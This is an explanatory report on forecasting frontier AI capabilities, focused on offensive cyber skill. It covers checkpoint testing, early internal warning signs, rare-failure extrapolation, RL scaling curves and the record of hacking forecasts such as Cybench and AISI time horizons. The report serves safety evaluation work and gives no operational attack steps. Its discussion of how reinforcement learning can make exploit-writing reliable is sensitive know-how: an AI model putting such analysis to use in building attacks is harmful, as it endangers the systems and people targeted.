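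*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows the effect in an open model from a Japanese research project. The developers created three side branches from the main run of an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate on each, finishing at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in every branch once the rate began to fall. They rose sharply again when the developers lowered the rate after about 10 trillion tokens, particularly on grade-school mathematics and a set of reasoning puzzles. A forecaster who took the scores from just before that point at face value would have underestimated the model.

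This problem can also make comparisons unfair in scaling research that uses intermediate checkpoints, as Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) warn in *EvoLM*. To avoid it, they trained more than 100 models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

A mid-run checkpoint also lacks post-training, so it may fail a hacking exercise however much it knows about software flaws.

### Testing a copy partway through

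Developers can correct for much of this by copying a checkpoint, training the copy further while lowering its learning rate, fine-tuning it briefly to follow instructions, and then testing it. The main run continues unaffected at its high learning rate.

Lowering the learning rate can be the most compute-intensive part of evaluating an unfinished model. NVIDIA lowered it over the last 5 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens used to train its open model Nemotron 3 Super, a fifth of the run. A shorter branch of 0.5 trillion tokens would use 2% of such a run's compute, and five branches would use 10%. For a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP, even 2% is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

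*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a substitute for lowering the learning rate that needs no extra training. NVIDIA averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints, which smooths out some of the fluctuation between them. The averaged models scored higher than the individual checkpoints while the learning rate was high, but the difference had almost vanished by the end of the run. That pattern suggests that averaging recovers some of the benefit of a lower rate. It doesn't establish that a developer could use the averaged score to forecast the final one accurately.

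The fine-tuning can take very little compute. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how SII and Xinxu AI trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned checkpoints on 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following data, passing through it once or twice. One pass used about 0.05% as many tokens as the main run, and fine-tuning all 23 checkpoints they compared used about 2%.

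The fine-tuned copies showed progress that was not visible in the raw checkpoints. The two scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so only changes within each column are meaningful. The amount of fine-tuning also differed, with two passes for the first two checkpoints and one for the last two.

| Training tokens so far | Average score of the raw checkpoint | Average score after brief fine-tuning |
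|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| 7 trillion | 60.8 | 66.8 |
| 8.1 trillion | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| 11.5 trillion | 65.2 | 72.9 |

Between 4.1 and 7 trillion training tokens, the raw score fell slightly while the fine-tuned score rose by 1.5 points. A safety team watching only the raw scores might have concluded that the model had stopped improving. The checkpoints also ranked differently on the two tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the ten later ones. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

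They also propose measuring how quickly a model improves during fine-tuning. The score after N units of fine-tuning data is roughly

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀),

where b is the score at the first measurement, taken after N₀ units, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose that one checkpoint starts at 20% on a dangerous task and gains 10 points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 10% and gains 20 points. The first will reach a danger line of 50% with 1,000 times the initial data, but the second needs only 100 times as much, although it looked safer at the start. This assumes that the straight line continues, and these tests included no RL.

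The same project shows how quickly a trial run can go out of date. SII and Xinxu AI trained two pilot models before the main run and revised the data and settings after each one. After 1 trillion tokens, the first pilot averaged 47.8 on 22 benchmarks, the second 52.0, and the main model 56.8. A forecast based on the first pilot would have been 9 points too low at that stage, even if it had perfectly predicted how scores rise during training. The team used the pilots to find faults and didn't try to extrapolate their scores. The team argues that a proxy study that could settle questions about architecture, data and infrastructure together would require as many resources as the run itself.

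Even a carefully prepared copy can't show what the rest of pre-training will add. Qi and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, after the same further training on mathematical text, fine-tuning and RL. They scored each model on its most common answer in 16 attempts. With 80 billion tokens of general pre-training, the larger model scored 20% and the smaller one 21%. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 35% and the smaller one 23%. Every model had a complete learning-rate schedule, so a high learning rate can't explain the jump. A developer who had tested the larger model only at 80 billion tokens would have seen no sign that its extra size would help at 160 billion.

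These models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier run passes 160 billion tokens very early. Still, the comparison supports repeating the tests throughout a run instead of relying on one successful trial.

### Early signs inside the network

Some abilities depend on simpler mechanisms that form first. Researchers who know which mechanisms to look for may be able to predict an ability while the model still fails every test of it.

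In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast the emergence of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Language models usually acquire it abruptly. Earlier research had found that induction builds on a previous-token head, a component that carries information from each token to the one after it. Howe measured how strongly this component had formed and raised an alarm when the measure passed a fixed threshold.

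He trained 30 very small models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. On average, the alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. The models acquired the ability in almost the same order as their alarms came, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A rule based on training loss ranked the models just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

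Howe also checked for false alarms by training 15 more models that couldn't acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of them triggered a warning. He then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten models with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in nine of ten trained on a different language.

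The rule failed in further experiments. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size, which is the amount of data in each update, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability's appearance. Howe found that the ratio between the two times was much steadier. Across 80 models, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded. He predicted that the ability would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did for all five models in a final blind test.

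The other failure was a false alarm. Howe designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful on its own, and the head then formed in all ten models that could never learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm required both the head and slight signs of copying.

If the same ratio held in a frontier run, an alarm on day 30 would mean the ability should arrive between day 33 and day 41. That would be enough time to pause the run, but not to build better security. There is no evidence yet that the ratio holds at that scale, because Howe tested a single ability in two-layer models on one consumer graphics card. He found the same order of events in the public checkpoints of three larger model families, but those checkpoints were too far apart in training to test the timing.

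Howe acknowledges several obstacles at the frontier. Researchers don't know the precursors of most dangerous abilities. A company usually has only one full-scale run, and it lacks the matching models without the ability that it would need to measure false alarms. A change in the training recipe can also disrupt the calibration. For hacking, researchers would first have to identify the internal mechanisms it depends on, and there may be no single one.

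*Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the research that could supply such knowledge. It lists forecasting a model's behavior as one use of studying how models learn, and warns that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. That warning applies here because a missing precursor is reassuring only if the ability can't develop by another route.

Internal measurements can also give early warning of more ordinary problems. The 30-billion-parameter model in *No Second Run* divides its work among many specialized parts, called experts. The load on the experts in one layer became increasingly uneven between about 2.2 and 6 trillion training tokens, while benchmark scores were still improving. The scores then largely leveled off. The developers say the uneven load and the plateau may be associated, but this concerns how well training is going more than what the model will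 be able to do.

### Rare behavior that small tests miss

Predicting rare behavior from a limited test has a mixed record even for finished models. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how badly a model might fail across billions of prompts after a test on far fewer. A tester scores each prompt by how close it brings the model to the failure, then looks only at the highest scores. If S(τ) is the share of prompts that score above τ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

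log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

The tester fits this line and extends it. For example, if one prompt in ten scores above 2 and one in a hundred scores above 3, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 7.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic in moderators' data. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and forecast the worst case for each from 44 prompts. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-case probability was 5 to 246 times the prediction.

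This can happen when the small test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 300 is of that kind, a random set of 44 will miss it about 86% of the time, while a random set of 1,000 will include at least one about 96% of the time. No way of drawing the line can make up for the missing prompts when the common ones carry little information about them.

The large factors come from the worst cases of a hard test. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and forecast only ten times as far, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores they tried, including a similar measure of offensive words. They also show that brief extra training can make a model's worst failures easier to predict, but a developer can give that training only to a model it already has.

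The experiment extrapolates from a few prompts to many for the same model, so it doesn't show that forecasts for larger models fail. It points more directly to a risk in testing checkpoints, because a checkpoint that fails to break into any of 44 servers may succeed against an unusual kind of server that the test left out. A developer also couldn't simply correct for the error it found in its previous model, because the error can vary widely between models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the forecast was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next one up and 246 for the largest.

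## Whether the gains from post-training can be forecast

Even careful tests of a pre-training checkpoint can't measure what RL will add, and RL seems to supply much of a modern model's skill at mathematics and programming. Once an RL run has begun, researchers can extrapolate its results with some success, at least for mathematics and a short way ahead. Forecasting the gain before the base model exists is harder, because the gain depends partly on training tasks and methods that the developer may not have yet.

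### How RL raises scores without lowering loss

RL on checkable tasks needs a verifier, a program that marks each attempt right or wrong. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known answer, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

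None of this rewards the model for predicting held-out text, and developers measure pre-training loss before RL starts. The loss figures that Kaplan compared therefore don't reflect the gain.

If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of 16 contains at least one success about 56% of the time if the model succeeds once in 20 attempts, but only 1.6% of the time if it succeeds once in 1,000. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* also makes the point that the model needs some prior chance of finding the answer. Companies raise that chance by collecting worked examples from human experts, and the podcast estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of them.

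Reinforcement learning (RL) suits programming because tests are easy to run. It should suit hacking too, because success is just as easy to check, and a developer can generate practice targets and score huge numbers of attempts without human graders. However, the main public studies of RL scaling cover mathematics, code, puzzles and games, so the size of the gain in hacking must largely be inferred.

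Long attacks are harder to train for than short exploits. In pre-training, the model gets a correct answer for every token. Reinforcement learning (RL) with a pass-or-fail mark at the end of each attempt gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from pre-training to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

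### Extending the curve of an RL run

The largest public study of how RL scales used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the model's score before RL, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

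In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Three repeated runs showed that the estimated ceiling was uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

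Forecasting one doubling of compute ahead is a short extrapolation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. A forecaster who has only the scores at 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours might instead assume that every doubling adds the same number of points.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Same gain from every doubling |
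|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| 320,000 | 58.8% | 73.3% |

The two forecasts differ by about one point after one more doubling of compute and by more than 14 points after four doublings. Frontier developers make compute increases of that size. Khatri and colleagues note that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

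Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared both shapes on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both shapes fitted the early data almost perfectly, so nobody could have told from that fit which one each run would follow. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady gain per doubling, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off, as the S-curve predicted.

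The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but not for coding and planning. One reason may be that Cheng's team tested skills outside the training problems, whereas Khatri's fits used problems from the same collection as the training set. A developer that trains mainly on mathematics and programming and wants to forecast hacking ability has the harder task of predicting a skill outside its training problems.

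A large developer has also published some evidence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the model's success on its training problems growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, with smooth gains on tasks it was not trained on. Meta calls these gains predictable, but it published the curves after the run. A forecast made before the run, with a stated margin of error, would be stronger evidence.

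There is little evidence on whether these gains can be forecast for agents. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents to play the game Craftax and found that the best model size and training settings followed power laws in compute. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP based on these laws set a new record of 54.0%. But the agent was not a language model, and the paper notes that earlier researchers had trouble predicting agents' average scores at larger scale because the scores didn't change smoothly. Khatri and colleagues left language-model agents to future work. None of these studies tests a forecast on tasks such as cyber ranges, which take a language model hours of work with software tools.

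### Linking the base model to the result of RL

To forecast the gains from RL during pre-training, a developer has to know how the base model affects what RL achieves, because it can't yet fit an S-curve to the start of the RL run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out sequences of possible moves, and ran RL on chess puzzles in 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

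Their formula for the final score is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here f(L) is the score after a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and depends on the pre-training loss L. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g, which depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, T.

Models with lower loss tended to score higher after RL, and the strength of this rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. Loss predicted scores after extensive RL better than scores before any RL. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster during RL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a current model scores 40% at the reference RL compute and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, while its successor scores 50% and gains 10. At 100 times the reference compute, they would score 56% and 70%. A forecaster who knew the successor's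 head start but assumed the current model's rate of gain would predict 66% for the successor.

This doesn't contradict Kaplan's comparison, because Shen's team kept the RL method and problems fixed, while Anthropic and OpenAI were improving theirs.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, using 14 checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. This scale is very far from the frontier. The formula also describes scores only before they level off, and it did not hold on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered.

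### Whether RL creates abilities or makes them reliable

OpenAI's Pachocki describes post-training as eliciting what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts.

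In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, by contrast, RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

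A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the rest, while the RL-trained model has a 60% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 problems on average and the RL-trained model solves 36. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly 80 and the RL-trained model solves only 60.

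Lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain most of this pattern. A model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning, but Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, because code has to pass every test. RL may also make a model's answers less varied, so that extra attempts add less, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern either. When the team increased the randomness of the trained model's answers to match the base model's, the trained model still fell behind.

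Later results are mixed. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that gave a small model 16,000 GPU-hours of RL and reported new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues most often saw the pattern that Yue's team had described, especially in mathematics. They found a clear exception on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, where RL improved results whether the model had few attempts or many.

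| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| After RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 51.0% |

The direction of RL's effect can depend on the training data. Adding programming problems to the mathematics training data reversed RL's effect on how many problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems.

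Cheng's team also examined the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After RL the model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to that question. This is only weak evidence that RL taught the model new strategies, because if the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that a sample of 16 won't include it. The team shows mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it picks strategies it already has.

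In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why success over 16 attempts improved so little. A model that gives a move a 4% probability will still sometimes play it, so these results are more consistent with RL drawing out existing abilities than the word "discovery" suggests.

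On current evidence, RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. Exceptions seem most likely on tasks where the base model almost never succeeds, and those tasks matter most for forecasting dangerous abilities. The experiments also used far smaller models and less RL than frontier companies do. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training in which an agent acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce new abilities.

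### What the base model's rare successes can warn of

If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a developer can look for warnings by giving the base model many attempts at a dangerous task. A model that writes an exploit once in 500 attempts may learn through RL to write it regularly. If RL instead creates the ability, the same test will find nothing.

Such a test can also overstate the danger. Yue and colleagues trained a base model with six RL algorithms. For every algorithm, the base model's success rate within 256 attempts was more than 40 points higher than the trained model's success rate on a single attempt. A developer that used the first figure to forecast the second would have greatly overestimated the gains from RL. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could lead to many false alarms.

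BoxNet shows that the warning can be too low even when it appears to overestimate the trained model. With 1,024 attempts each, the base model reached 34% and the trained model reached 51%. The base model's score looks high only against the trained model's 9.9% on a single attempt, and an attacker can usually retry.

Long tasks create a further problem. Suppose an attack needs three steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is one in a million, so 1,000 full attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 12.5%, even though the base model could already do each step occasionally. A tester can reduce this problem by starting the model at each step separately, since 1,000 attempts at a single step should produce about ten successes.

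The method also assumes that the model learns from its own attempts. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model enabled a smaller one to solve problems that its base model could not. A developer with a stronger model in-house could therefore use distillation to add abilities that the base model would not have shown in any number of attempts.

### Tools, scaffolding and more computation

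People can also improve a model's performance after all training has ended. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the techniques known at the time, including prompting methods, tools such as web browsers, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that organizes a model's work, for example by splitting a task into steps and giving the model the result of each step.

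"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) compares post-training techniques by estimating their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would improve scores by the same amount. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. If each tenfold increase adds 12 points to a benchmark, a fivefold gain is worth about 8 points and a twentyfold gain about 16. Some of the techniques required fine-tuning, but it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

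Those figures come from a review of results published before reasoning models. Adding the old gain from prompting to the gain from RL in a modern forecast may count the same improvement twice, because chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting method and companies later trained models to use it.

More recent figures combine the effects of several improvements. Epoch AI found that its capability index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The faster rise includes the effects of RL and longer reasoning, and perhaps other improvements, and the index alone can't separate them.

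On one task, BoxNet, allowing the base model 1,024 attempts raised its score by 30 points, while RL raised its single-attempt score by 6 points. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognize the successful one, which is easy with an exploit. In principle, a developer can measure the gain from extra attempts on its current model and plot how the score rises with the computing budget.

But the curve may change with the next model. Meta penalized long reasoning during Muse Spark's RL. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by lengthening its solutions. A forecast that assumed a fixed number of tokens per problem would have been wrong at each stage about the compute needed to solve a problem. Outsiders also add uncertainty, because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a wide range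 of people can improve a model in these ways without the developer's involvement.

### What a developer knows when pre-training starts

At the start of pre-training, a developer has a forecast of the base model's loss, the RL curves of its earlier models and a planned budget for RL. If it intends to reuse its last recipe on similar tasks, it can use these to make a rough forecast of the kind that worked in the chess experiments. The forecast would be better for mathematics, where the curves have been steadier, than for long tasks that use tools.

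A company can even decide on a much larger RL run after pre-training ends, because RL can use far less compute than pre-training. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by about a third. A company can also return to an old base model later, as OpenAI planned to do with the one behind GPT-6.1 Astra.

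Methods are harder to anticipate because small changes can move the ceiling. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecaster using the earlier curve would have concluded that no amount of RL could take the model past 52%. They also found that some methods that perform best in small trials do worse than others in long runs, so a developer can't always tell early which recipe it will end up using.

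A company knows some of its post-training tasks before pre-training ends, because hiring experts and building practice environments takes time. If it has already ordered thousands of hacking exercises, it has reason to expect a larger gain in hacking than its old curves imply. But pre-training lasts for months, and the company can add unplanned tasks during that time.

A developer can allow for new methods and tasks by widening the error range on its forecast, based on how far past results differed from forecasts. Once pre-training ends, it can use a short RL run to measure the beginning of the RL performance curve.

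## How well cyber capability has been forecast

A developer that bases its error range on how far off past forecasts were needs a record of those forecasts and their results. The public record for hacking begins in early 2025 and contains only a few forecasts precise enough to check, most of which were too low.

### A forecast from early 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well the best models would perform as agents about a year later. They used training compute and release date, both of which a forecaster can estimate before a model exists. Release date is a proxy for compute and better algorithms, since developers gain both over time.

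They converted each input, compute or date, into a benchmark score in three ways, which gave six methods. Two methods fit an S-curve directly from the input to the score. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert that measure into the score with an S-curve, as Ruan and colleagues did.

One measure of ability was a weighted sum of benchmark scores, like Ruan's general factor. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

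Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best rating is 1,300 today and rises by 100 points a year. If a rating of 1,350 corresponds to a score of 50% on a test and the S-curve has a slope of 0.01 per rating point, the best model scores 38% today and should score 62% next year and 82% the year after.

Pimpale's team tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the best scores among newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

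| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Benchmark factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The benchmark factor did best, but many frontier models lacked the scores needed to calculate it, so the team used release dates and Arena ratings for its real forecasts. The forecasts covered Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real software bugs.

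Each forecast had a low version, which assumed a simple agent with a few basic tools, and a high version, which assumed the best public software for running a model as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the team's simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple agent | January 2026, best agent | Best agent reaches 90% (95% interval) |
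|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The software forecast was fairly good. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high forecast for January was several points too optimistic, but the result fell between the two versions.

The hacking forecast was too slow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview, in the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, essentially saturated Cybench, scoring about as high as the test allows. April was eight months before the forecast's central date for a 90% score, at the very start of its interval. The team had in effect put the chance of reaching 90% that early at about one in forty.

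Pimpale and colleagues had warned about two likely causes. They fitted nearly all their curves to models from before the shift to long reasoning, so the forecasts left out gains from extra computation when a model is used. They also thought few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench results, which would explain why the high forecast for Cybench was only 11 points above the low one, compared with 33 points for SWE-Bench. The Cybench curve started from scores that understated what the models of early 2025 could do. The test of the methods couldn't reveal either problem, because some of its forecasts reached only two months ahead.

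### How quickly the time horizon grows

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before release, and tracks their hacking ability with a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented that figure to the public in December. By February 2026, AISI had changed its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second.

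Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above even the faster trend. AISI had tested its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model in the earlier data had much effect on the estimate, but this kind of check can't establish whether later models will follow the trend.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's result of 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take more than three years at the November rate and nearly two at the February rate. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and with the same token limit, less than a year after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The true forecast error could be smaller, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line and human experts have timed few of the longest tasks.

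Other researchers have measured similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. A forecaster who used the longer history for a more reliable trend would have predicted slower progress.

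### Why a saturated test can't date the next threshold

Mythos Preview scored perfectly on the longest tasks in AISI's collection, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Forecasters can conclude that the model's horizon is long, but testers cannot estimate a horizon beyond 12 hours without seeing where the model starts to fail.

Suppose one model has a 50% time horizon of 100 hours and another has one of 1,000 hours. With β equal to 1, the time-horizon formula gives them success rates of about 89% and 99% on 12-hour tasks. If each tried six such tasks once, the weaker model would solve all six about half the time and the stronger one 93% of the time. Either model could therefore easily get a perfect score, even though more than 15 months of progress separates them at a doubling time of 4.7 months. A forecaster who used that score to estimate when models will reach a 2,000-hour horizon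 could be wrong by more than a year just from misjudging the current horizon.

AISI limits the models it tests to 2.5 million tokens partly to delay this problem. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable but understates their capability by a growing amount, because AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and scores are still rising at that point.

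Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the old trend doesn't carry over. Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the model had seen the test's vulnerabilities during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. That leaves room to measure a successor, but forecasters need scores from several generations of models on the new test before they have a trend to extend.

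### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a cyber capability index to try to overcome the limits of single tests. The index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known vulnerability. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. In April and May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organizations rose far above its 2025 level, but Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only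 one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

Others disagree that the model was a surprise. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate compares published scores and puts the model on the cyber trend or a few weeks ahead of it, about level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says comparisons like this might miss a jump because some of the early results came from a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated. Both reasons are convincing, and the harder tests that show the biggest gap came out later. However, Epoch AI's own interval still includes a modest lead of three months.

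thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that the model fits the trend once one accounts for its larger size and the time that had passed, although developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. For a forecaster inside Anthropic, that would be good news, since the company knew how large the model would be before training it. Outsiders didn't, and could only extend a line through time. forecastingaifutures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, finds a jump in Anthropic's general capability as well, which makes it less likely that hacking ability rose on its own.

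The lead gives a rough safety margin. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead of schedule has a time horizon 2.8 times as long as expected, and one 13 months ahead has a horizon almost seven times as long. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI's index and AISI's horizons measure somewhat different skills. But a developer that planned to have its safeguards ready just as the trend reached a threshold would have needed them more than half a year earlier.

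### General ability and training on attacks

If hacking skill comes mostly from general ability, forecasters can largely predict it from a forecast of general ability. If it comes mostly from training on attacks, they need to know what is in the training data and which tasks the developer plans to use in reinforcement learning.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these cyber skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI has also warned that cyber skills are emerging from general progress in AI, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether the company expected the skills. The leak in spring 2026 showed that Anthropic knew of a step change before the public did, but by then it had a model to test. No forecast made before the training run has become public.

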